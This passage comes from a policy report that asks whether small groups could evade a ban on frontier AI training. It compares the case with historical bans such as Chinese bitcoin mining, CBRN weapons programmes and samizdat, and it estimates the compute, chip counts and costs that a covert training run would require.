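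Miners who stayed in China relied mostly on small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity. A big mining farm would have been much harder to hide, and its owner was more likely to have the money to ship the machines overseas. The ban therefore displaced many large operations, but smaller ones could still run.

Xinjiang, a large, thinly populated region in the west, later became a centre of illegal mining. A miner there who resumed in late 2024 said in an interview relayed by ForkLog that the region produces a lot of energy it cannot send elsewhere, so people use it for mining. This suggests why officials might tolerate mining even though the national government wanted it to stop. A local power company with surplus electricity loses a paying customer whenever police close a site.

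Enforcement in China has become stricter. TheMinerMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reported rumours of police raids in October 2025, and Philpot says action in Xinjiang was still reducing hidden capacity in mid-2026. Between those dates, China's estimated hashrate fell by about a fifth, while the world's fell by about a tenth. Bitcoin also lost around half its value from the October 2025 peak, which made many older machines unprofitable everywhere. Police pressure may explain why China lost more than other countries, but low prices probably account for a good part of its decline.

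Five years after the government banned mining, the remaining 115 EH/s would consume about 2.3 gigawatts, as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. This estimate assumes that the machines use very roughly 20 joules for every trillion guesses, as a recent model does.

Other countries' bans are harder to judge. Iran licenses some miners and has repeatedly ordered shutdowns when electricity ran short. Its share of world mining fell from 3.1% in August 2021 to 0.1% in January 2022 by Cambridge's count, but Iranian miners could have hidden their locations too. Iran's hashrate fell again in 2026, from about 9 EH/s to 2, after American and Israeli strikes damaged its power supply. In Venezuela, mining grew by about a fifth in the quarter when the government reaffirmed a total ban. But the state apparently runs most of the machines there, so this growth is weak evidence that private miners can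 defy the law.

### Why some controls lasted

Whether a substitute was available seems to have mattered most. Methamphetamine producers found other forms of their ingredient, and later their customers found other producers. The few customers of a rare LSD laboratory had no similar supplier to turn to. Bitcoin miners had no substitute for their machines but did not need one, because they could run them as well on electricity in Texas or Kazakhstan as in China.

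Because the ingredient had few suppliers, closing two companies was enough to disrupt the American methamphetamine market in 1995. The disruption didn't last, because profits were high and the ingredient still had a legal market, so other suppliers stepped in. A government trying to control such a chokepoint has to keep watching for new suppliers after it closes the old ones. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* reviewed several such disruptions and found that they were temporary and that it was unclear why some worked and others failed.

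Profit also kept miners breaking the law after doing so became dangerous. They could sell bitcoins to strangers anywhere in the world and use the money to pay for power, a landlord's silence or new machines. Raising costs can push out the producers with the thinnest margins, but in a profitable trade the rest may do better once those competitors leave.

### How far does mining resemble AI training?

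Bitcoin mining and AI training both need specialised chips, cheap power and a way to remove heat. Sites that suit one often suit the other, and Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. But a bitcoin machine can only make the guesses that mining requires, so the operators of a hidden mining farm would have to replace all its machines to train AI.

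Mining is also easier to spread across many sites than AI training. Mining machines make their guesses independently and need only an ordinary internet connection. An owner can split a thousand of them among a hundred sheds and lose almost nothing, and if police raid one shed, the other ninety-nine keep earning. Training a large model usually requires chips to exchange results every few seconds or faster, over links much quicker than a home connection. This favours putting the chips in one building, where a single raid could end the project.

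Bitcoin mining also pays at any scale. One machine in a garage earns roughly as much as one in a large farm, and mining pools pay out every day. A group with a thousandth of the chips it needs for a training run doesn't get a useful fraction of a model, and it has to keep paying for power and staff until the run is finished. It would then have to sell an illegal product without attracting attention, or do without the income. A cult or a group of dissidents might accept that, but few people who mine bitcoin for money would.

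Running a finished model is much closer to mining, because a single machine can often do it and the owner gets something useful at once. China's experience suggests that many small operators would keep running models despite a ban, especially where local officials had little reason to search for them.

China never tried to cut off the supply of bitcoin mining machines, but a ban on AI could also restrict sales of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Without such a restriction, a small cluster would be easy to miss. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would allow at most sixteen H100s outside a registered facility. That many chips draw about 20 kilowatts, as much as six bitcoin mining machines.

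## When have bans stopped small groups, and how often?

China's ban on bitcoin mining drove out many large operators, but small ones kept mining. Most other bans have had similarly mixed results. The table below compares eighteen cases. A controlled input is something the authorities restricted or could withhold. A product is copyable if people could duplicate it cheaply instead of making it from scratch.

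| Who, and what they sought | Controlled input? | Copyable? | Visible? | Did it pay? | How the ban did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, germ weapons | Yes, a dangerous strain | No | Little | No | Poor results |
| Aum, nerve gas | Hardly, ingredients were on sale | No | Somewhat | No | Delayed it, then failed |
| IRA, mortars | Partly | Designs only | Attacks, not workshops | No | Failed |
| David Hahn, a reactor | Yes, uranium | No | Little | No | Poor results |
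| Ghost-gun kits | Yes, from a few firms | No | Sellers were | Yes | Partly deterred |
| Printed guns | No | Files only | Little | Rarely | Failed so far |
| Samizdat | No | Yes, with errors | Somewhat | No | Ended a bulletin after 15 years, but texts survived |
| PGP | No | Yes, exactly | Fully | No | Failed |
| Starlink users in Iran | Yes, terminals and service | No | Little | Only for sellers | Mixed |
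| Swarm, satellites | Yes, a radio licence | No | Fully | Yes | Failed once |
| He Jiankui, edited babies | No | No | Little, until announced | No | Poor results |
| Clonaid, a human clone | No | No | Claims, not laboratory | Unclear | Unclear |
| Embryo-editing companies | Yes, FDA consent | No | Fully | Not yet | No known pregnancy so far |
| John Zhang, a three-parent baby | No | No | After the birth | Not clear | Displaced to Mexico |
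| Make Sunsets, cooling the climate | No | No | Fully | Barely | Displaced from Mexico, tiny scale |
| Small methamphetamine laboratories | Yes, cold medicine | Recipes only | Little | Yes | Fewer laboratories, same supply |
| Pickard and Apperson, LSD | Rare skill | No | Little | Yes | Failed for years, until the arrests |
| Bitcoin miners in China | Machines, but still on sale | No | Large sites were | Yes | Large farms displaced |

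Six of the eighteen cases reached their goal at home: the IRA, the makers of printed guns, PGP's author, Swarm, Aum's chemists and the two LSD makers. Fear of the police delayed Aum by more than a year, and agents eventually caught the LSD makers. Three others got poor results, three took the work to another country, and the remaining six are mixed or unclear. The table includes no particular group that gave up before starting because of a ban, although the fall in the number of small methamphetamine laboratories implies that many would-be producers did.

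### Which features went with success

Bans were least effective against things people could copy. Once a text, a program or a gun file had spread, no government in these cases managed to remove it from circulation. The KGB ended a bulletin by arresting its editors, but readers kept the old issues.

Controlling an input worked best where the input had no substitute and hardly any legal trade, as with Hahn's uranium. It worked less well where millions of people also bought the input as cold medicine. Smugglers can defeat a control on small, valuable goods if a foreign supplier keeps running the service those goods depend on, as happened with satellite dishes in Iran.

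Seeing what a group was doing helped the authorities only as far as the law let them act. Swarm and Make Sunsets worked almost entirely in public, yet nobody from either company went to prison and neither company closed. Profit drew in new methamphetamine suppliers and kept miners at work, but it also gave Swarm and the gun-kit companies a business to lose, so regulators could put pressure on them.

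Some cases don't fit this pattern. Aum's chemists succeeded in making nerve gas, even though it could not be copied and earned nothing, and neighbours complained about the smell. They succeeded largely because Japan had no specific law against the work and the police hesitated. The LSD makers had such rare skills that hardly anyone could replace them, but they still supplied much of a country before they were caught.

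These patterns are suggestive at best. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, which can bias ratings such as "little" or "somewhat". The cases also differ in what the law forbade and how strictly it was enforced.

### Violent groups that built things for themselves

Besides Aum and the IRA, Ackerman's comparison of engineering by violent groups covered the submarines of the Colombian guerrilla army FARC, a private radio network run by the Mexican cartel Los Zetas, Hamas's tunnels, and the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan. Some of this work impressed Ackerman, but he warned that success is not guaranteed.

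According to Rivinius, the FARC and Los Zetas arguably turned to engineering because, like the IRA, they needed a technology they could not get from outside. Most of the groups in the study were far too large to count as small, and several controlled territory or had a safe place to work. Mortars, tunnels, submarines and radios were also old inventions, so the comparison is weak evidence about groups attempting new science.

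Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, add an organisational culture that embraces learning, a trait missing from the earlier list of five. Aum lacked such a culture, and its project leaders told Asahara what he wanted to hear.

The study covered only groups that had attempted something ambitious, with no comparable groups that wanted a technology but dropped the idea. It can therefore suggest what successful groups have in common, but not how often groups succeed.

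### Counting attempts at forbidden weapons

The POICN database gives a broader view than a set of famous cases. Researchers at the University of Maryland compiled it from public reports of attempts by non-state groups to get or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had 517 events from 1990 to 2017 when Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*. Of these, 224 involved use, according to *Breaking taboos*, an article on insurgents and such weapons.

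An event can be anything from talk to an attack. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014), in *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN*, divided events into three levels, shown here with the American figures for 1990 to 2013:

| Level | What it includes | Events in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plot or pursuit | Anything from discussing a weapon to trying and failing to get one | 35 |
| Possession | Getting the material but not using it | 6 |
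| Attack | Any use of the material | 47 |

The lowest level combines interest with pursuit, so a group that only talked counts the same as one that tried and failed to buy a material. In 53 of the 88 events, somebody obtained a material, and in 47 of those 53 somebody used it. The remaining six are probably an undercount, because people who keep a poison and never use it are the least likely to appear in a newspaper. The figures may therefore exaggerate the extent to which getting the material is the main obstacle.

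The current version of the dataset has 593 events up to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks (Binder 2025, in *Foundational Datasets*). Binder's percentages imply that roughly half of the 456 or so chemical events reached the stage of an attack, compared with about a fifth of the 132 biological ones. About 18 events involved attempts to get nuclear material, and none led to a nuclear explosion. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing and cannot spread from person to person.

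Carrying out an attack isn't enough to count as success when judging a ban. Only 65 of the 284 attacks are known to have killed anyone with the weapon, though the public record doesn't give the number of deaths for 28 others. The known death toll over 35 years is 546. Ackerman and Jacome, who define a weapon of mass destruction by catastrophic harm, found no unequivocal case of a non-state group using one.

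Most events involved crude methods, so there were far fewer serious programmes. *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* (Leitenberg, 2018) covers the main ones. Al-Qaeda gave its anthrax work to a man with a bachelor's degree who had tested blood and urine for the Malaysian army, and al-Qaeda never had a dangerous strain. An Iraqi insurgent network recruited two chemists in turn to make chemical weapons, and both were incompetent.

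Islamic State did better, making sulphur mustard, a blistering agent, in 2015, apparently thanks to a single French national. By Leitenberg's count, this was the first time a non-state group had synthesised a chemical warfare agent since Aum, about 22 years earlier. The product was poor and caused no reported deaths, even though the group controlled the city of Mosul and had a substantial income.

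### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for the opposite kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* seeks examples in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated:

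- Large-scale climate engineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century, but opposition from scientists and environmentalists has held back the necessary experiments.
- Some countries gave up nuclear power at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year, after local protests grew into national movements.
- Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the ethics boards that approve research tend to resist them.

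The page also lists eleven plausible cases that nobody there has investigated, including the genetic engineering of humans. Grace (2022) uses a similar list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* to argue that economic forces are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year.

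This evidence counts against the idea that people inevitably build whatever is profitable. It is much weaker evidence about small groups, because the decisions were made by governments, drug companies and ethics boards, which have reputations to protect. Climate engineering and human genetic engineering are both on the list, yet Make Sunsets went ahead with the first on a small scale, and He Jiankui went ahead with the second, though badly. Restraint by large institutions may still hold small groups back indirectly, because it leaves them with less published research and fewer trained people to draw on.

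The researchers also found these cases by brainstorming and asking around for examples of restraint, so their list can prove that restraint happens but not how often.

### The cases that nobody hears about

People generally hear about a forbidden project because the police caught it, it succeeded in public, or somebody boasted about it. A chemist who reads about the penalties and drops the idea leaves no record. This selection problem affects every count of how well bans work.

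News coverage can make illegal projects seem much more successful than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundred groups want to build something illegal. The ban deters eighty of them, fifteen start and quietly give up, and the other five make the news, three of them because they succeeded. A researcher who relies on the news will find a 60% success rate. The true rate is 15% among groups that tried and 3% among groups that wanted to.

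Binder's database has traces of these missing cases. It includes 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder suspects that others who carried out conventional attacks may have first looked into unconventional weapons undetected. All 22 events attributed to anti-abortion activists were attacks, and the report gives their "success" as 100%. More likely, some plans never led to an attack and went unreported.

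The gaps also vary by country. The United States accounts for about a fifth of the events and a third of the known individuals, which Binder attributes mainly to its open courts. Even when authorities stop a plot, outsiders may not learn how. *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry* found that searches and surveillance were common reasons for success, but that the sources often gave no reason.

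Hidden successes bias the record the other way. Someone who uses a weapon in public reveals that they had it, so few successful attacks can have gone unnoticed. But a drug laboratory may run for years before anyone finds it. A group that ran a forbidden AI model in private would be more like the laboratory, so finding no violations would be weak evidence that the ban was working.

### How little a run of failures proves

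Even if the record were complete and showed that fifteen groups had all tried something and failed, the chance of success could still be well above zero.

Let q be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − q)^n. Statisticians usually look for the largest q that would still produce n straight failures at least 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives roughly 3/n. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who took their lack of disasters with a new operation as proof that it was safe.

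Fifteen failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of nearly one in five. The rule gives 3/15, or 20%, but it is an approximation meant for more than thirty attempts. The exact formula gives 18%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

The row for two attempts matches the known anthrax programmes of Aum and al-Qaeda, and the row for eighteen matches the nuclear events in the Maryland data. We therefore can't conclude from these counts alone that either task is beyond a small group, especially since some of the eighteen nuclear events may have been only talk.

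The bound is the highest rate that fits the record, not the most likely one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, warns that using such bounds out of caution can lead to errors in further calculations. Applying the 18% bound from fifteen failures to twenty new attempts gives a 98% chance that at least one succeeds, although nobody has ever succeeded. The paper recommends using all the available information instead. In the nuclear case we have a lot of it, because we know that the groups lacked enriched uranium and why it is so hard to get.

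### What changes when many groups try

Even when each group is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can be high if many try. If each of n attempts has the same independent chance q of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
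| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The number of groups that a ban deters matters as much as the difficulty of the task. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from a hundred to ten lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to 10%.

One successful evasion of a ban matters more when the product is easy to copy, because a person who obtains a forbidden file can give it to everybody, while a person who makes an illegal gun has only that gun.

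Groups often fail for the same reason, but this calculation treats their attempts as independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some obstacle defeats every small group, and a 10% chance that no such obstacle exists and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, as in the second row. But the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 10% instead of 63%, because more attempts don't help if the obstacle exists.

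Repeated attempts by the same people are not independent either. Aum was behind the first surge of attacks in the database, and the Chinese government attributed 22 events in 1998 to a single group. The database therefore contains fewer independent attempts than events.

Ackerman and Jacome argue that the first group to succeed, even by luck, encourages others by proving that it can be done. They cite several jihadist groups that took up armed drones in quick succession. Such imitation makes a second success much more likely than the formula implies. The chance that an attempt succeeds can also rise over time as tools get cheaper and training gets easier to find, so a record from the 1990s may be a poor guide to the 2030s.

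### Rough odds for each type of technology

The ranges below are judgements, because the record is too limited to calculate them from. Each is a guess at the chance that a capable small group, making a serious attempt under an enforced ban, would get a working result within about five years.

| What the task depends on | Examples | Judged chance |
|---|---|---|
| A guarded material with almost no legal trade | Nuclear weapon | Under 1% |
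| A controlled organism and rare practical skill | Germ weapon that could kill many people | 1–10% |
| Ingredients with a large legal trade | Nerve gas, methamphetamine | 20–70% |
| Advanced science in a willing clinic | Gene-edited baby | 20–50%, but under 10% for good work |
| Known engineering with ordinary parts | Mortars, home-made guns | 60–95% |
| Equipment that needs outside power or service | Bitcoin mining, satellite internet | 60–90% on a small scale, under 20% on a large one |
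| Copying something that already exists | Banned texts, encryption software | Over 95% |

The nuclear figure is far below the 15% bound because every group would face the same shortage of material. The range for germ weapons applies to outsiders, not to trained insiders like the suspected sender of the 2001 anthrax letters. The range for ingredients is wide because amateurs routinely made methamphetamine, but of the three organisations that seriously tried to make chemical warfare agents, one failed and another made a poor product despite controlling a city.

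Different AI tasks belong in different rows of the table. Running a model whose weights are already public is close to copying, except that it requires hardware. A new frontier model has to be trained before anyone can copy it, and the chips for training are legally traded in large numbers but made by only a few companies. Whether a group could hide enough chips depends on how much computation the forbidden model needs.

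## How much computing power would a forbidden model need?

The legal limits proposed so far range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, while the largest training run with a public estimate used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who knows how many chips a group has can work out how long the group would need to reach each figure and roughly what that would cost.

### Chips, months and dollars

To estimate training compute, developers usually multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, use this convention. A model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion word fragments of training data would take about 10^24 FLOP. The running time is then:

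time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used)

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10^15 operations a second, but chips are idle for much of a training run while data arrives from memory or from other chips. If a group reaches 40% of the rated speed, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Training compute | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
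|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 0.7 million | $1.9–2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 50 years | 290 days | 7 million | $19–25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 500 years | 8 years | 70 million | $190–250 million |

The costs are based on two H100 rental prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Rental prices rose again in the last week of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These are prices for legal customers, and a group that had to hide would probably pay more.

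Assuming that amateurs would use 40% of their chips' capacity is also optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for two Chinese companies, whose chips have the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 20%, all the times and costs in the table would double.

The sixteen chips that the draft agreement would leave outside registered facilities could reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and about 2 × 10^23 in a year.

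A frontier model would be much harder to train. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. At October's transaction price, the same run would cost about $670 million, and a thousand H100s would take 28 years to finish it. Epoch AI's estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but many developers don't disclose how much compute they use, so newer models may have used more.

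### Why the final run is only part of the bill

These figures cover one successful run with a known recipe. Before that run, a developer tests methods on smaller models, generates training data, repeats failed jobs, and sometimes trains whole models that it never releases. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers experiment to be sure their methods are right before they commit to a long and expensive run.

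Denain and Wu provide the best evidence on how developers divide their compute. They compared the estimated cost of final training runs with what MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI each spent on research and development (R&D) compute over about a year. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong, while the OpenAI figure is based on press reports.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
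|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If a small group divided its money the same way and spent $19 million on a 10^25 run, it would spend $84 million to $198 million in total. By the definition used here, no small group has that much.

A group could probably get by with less. Frontier companies have to find out which ideas work, but a follower can read about the successful ones and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai was also a follower and its share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle this. They also measured spending rather than operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of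 spending.

The first table understates the cost of reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model has to write long answers before the program can score them, and chips use little of their capacity while it writes. Denain and Wu assume they use no more than about 20%, which makes each operation at least twice as expensive as in the table.

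Data and staff cost money too. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). For older models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. A cult whose members had the necessary skills and worked without pay would avoid most of the staff costs.

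A small group would also avoid one of an AI company's biggest expenses, running models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference.

A well-funded group with $30 million for computing might spend a fifth of it on the final training run. At $2.74 per chip-hour, that would buy about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, which came out at the end of 2024. This is three times the draft agreement's ceiling but less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, the group's whole $30 million would last about seven hours.

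### How quickly the requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as developers find better methods and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, even though part of it comes from the data. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need 10^26 / r^t FLOP after t years. It will need 10^24 FLOP when r^t = 100, which takes log 100 / log r years.

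| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could do it in one year | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

A ban looks secure for most of a decade at the slowest rate but could be at risk within two years at the fastest. Researchers' estimates of the rate differ by at least this much.

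The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It counted only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches a similar figure from the price of running models. The cost of achieving a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For open-weight models, the fall was about 3-fold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

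The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). Scher, who also worked on the draft agreement, picked out models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model. Trend lines through these models gave a weighted average of about 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

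Ho's team measured how much methods had improved, whereas Scher measured how quickly others catch up once somebody has reached a new level. Catching up is easier because a newcomer can use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability using 3% of the training compute, but somebody had to train the teacher first. The period Scher studied also included the rapid spread of reinforcement learning, which Ho's earlier study left out.

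Scher's method is also fragile, because a single unusual model can change the slope of a trend line. The individual lines gave rates from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A reader objected that the results depended on two models whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. Scher repeated the analysis without them, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Progress also looks faster than it is because developers increasingly train for the tests, and because newer models use more computing power to answer each question, which improves their scores without adding to training compute.

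Anson Ho, the lead author of the 3-fold estimate, now gives a best guess of 10-fold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. In an article for Epoch AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but argues that a rate of several-fold a year is still likely because different methods support it. In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year.

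Scher's kind of measure fits a small group better, because the group would be trying to repeat what others have done. But much of that fast progress came from companies that kept releasing better models for others to learn from. A ban that stopped those companies would slow the followers too, so 60-fold a year seems much too high under such a ban.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it does not hold for the most important advance of the period.

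They took a small modern model and replaced its improved components one at a time with older versions, measuring how much more compute it needed to match its original performance. Most components cut compute by less than half, and all the components together cut it by less than a factor of 10. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

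Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach's team extended this trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain. A change in how developers balance model size against the amount of data also mattered more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the team could reconstruct.

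If this pattern holds, new methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues think that for training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, which is slower than hardware improved.

Patel and Han also found slow progress at small scale. They trained models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by only 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, going from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would take about ten years. Better data contributed 12-fold over the whole period and better model designs 3.7-fold. Patel and Han suspect that carefully selecting data helps small models most, because small models have less room for useless material. This would favour small groups, who can already download the improved data.

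But the "small" runs in these experiments used far less computing power than a determined group could manage. Sixteen H100s can do 10^19 FLOP in under half an hour. A group with 10^23 FLOP would be above the scale at which Gundlach's team calculated the 352-fold gain, so it could get most of the Transformer's benefit just by using a modern recipe. The finding matters more for future methods, some of which may only help in runs too large for any small group.

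There are other reasons for caution. The largest models in Gundlach's experiments had 29 million weights, so the team had to extrapolate a very long way. It also did not test the effect of better data. Ho's team had looked in its own dataset for gains that grow with scale and concluded they were negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's finding but suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If a ban kept all training runs small, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale.

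### Would a ban on research slow this down?

The draft agreement's restrictions on research are meant to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some restriction of this kind to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Such a ban could slow progress. Researchers could no longer publish openly, so groups would not learn of each other's discoveries, and companies would stop spending billions of dollars a year on experiments. A ceiling on compute would also make some discoveries harder, because a method that saves a lot of compute in a large run may look unremarkable in a small one. Gundlach and his colleagues point out that such a limit can therefore slow both the discovery and the use of better methods.

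Nobody has measured how large these effects would be. Much of the recent improvement came from data, and people can test ways of filtering data with modest equipment. Published methods would also remain available, so a group that has not yet caught up with them could improve for some time without discovering anything. A small group's ability to make real advances depends on the people it can attract.

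### Reaching today's level or keeping up

A group limited to 10^24 FLOP could still train better models each year as training methods improved. If those improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of capability 10-fold a year, the group could match in two years what takes 10^26 FLOP today. But large developers would use the better methods too, and they would also add more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. If that continued for two years, the largest training run would go from 500 times the group's compute to 12,500 times.

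So the group would steadily gain ability while falling further behind the frontier. The widening gap would matter to a startup, because customers can usually buy the better model, but it should reassure legislators less. If a model at today's frontier could help automate AI research or attack computer networks, it could do so even if a licensed company had a stronger one, although defenders with stronger models might limit the damage.

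If a ban stopped frontier development everywhere, small groups would have a fixed target to approach. If only some countries had a ban, groups there would stay behind the leading developers elsewhere but could learn from their published work.

### Should the limits fall over time?

To keep the permitted level of ability constant, governments would have to lower the compute limit as fast as methods improve. If methods improve 10-fold a year, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop within two years to 10^22, where the draft agreement now sets the boundary for unsupervised training. The cluster limit would have to fall too, because in less than three years at that rate, sixteen H100s could train in one year a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today.

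Lower limits affect more people. A limit of thousands of chips applies to a few companies, but a limit of four or five would also cover university departments and hobbyists, who are harder to inspect and more likely to resent it. Barnett accepts that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model.

Critics of compute limits also argue that compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with fewer operations than its predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models of its time, despite its enormous training run. Under a compute limit, the older or less efficient model would count as the greater threat. Such a limit also leaves out gains made after training, when a model can often solve harder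 problems if its owner lets it run for longer.

These examples show that compute is a poor way to rank large models, but they are weaker evidence that a small group could do without it. The company that made GPT-5 spent billions of dollars on computing that year, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's total development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set their ceiling low. But several capable models are only slightly above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A group doing that much training today would need roughly 3 million chip-hours, or a thousand H100s for about four months.

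## Could a small group get the chips?

Today anyone with about $2 million can legally rent a thousand H100s for a month, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP. Under a ban, a small group would have to find chips that the authorities had failed to control, because it could not make its own.

### Why nobody makes AI chips at home

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* lists three steps in making AI chips: design, fabrication and packaging. Engineers first draw up a blueprint. A factory then prints the pattern onto silicon, using machines that use extreme ultraviolet light and can make features smaller than a virus. Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive memory that feeds it data. The table follows Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), except for the packaging row, which comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

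| What a chip needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML, in the Netherlands, alone |
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, for nearly all AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | TSMC |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei are the largest |

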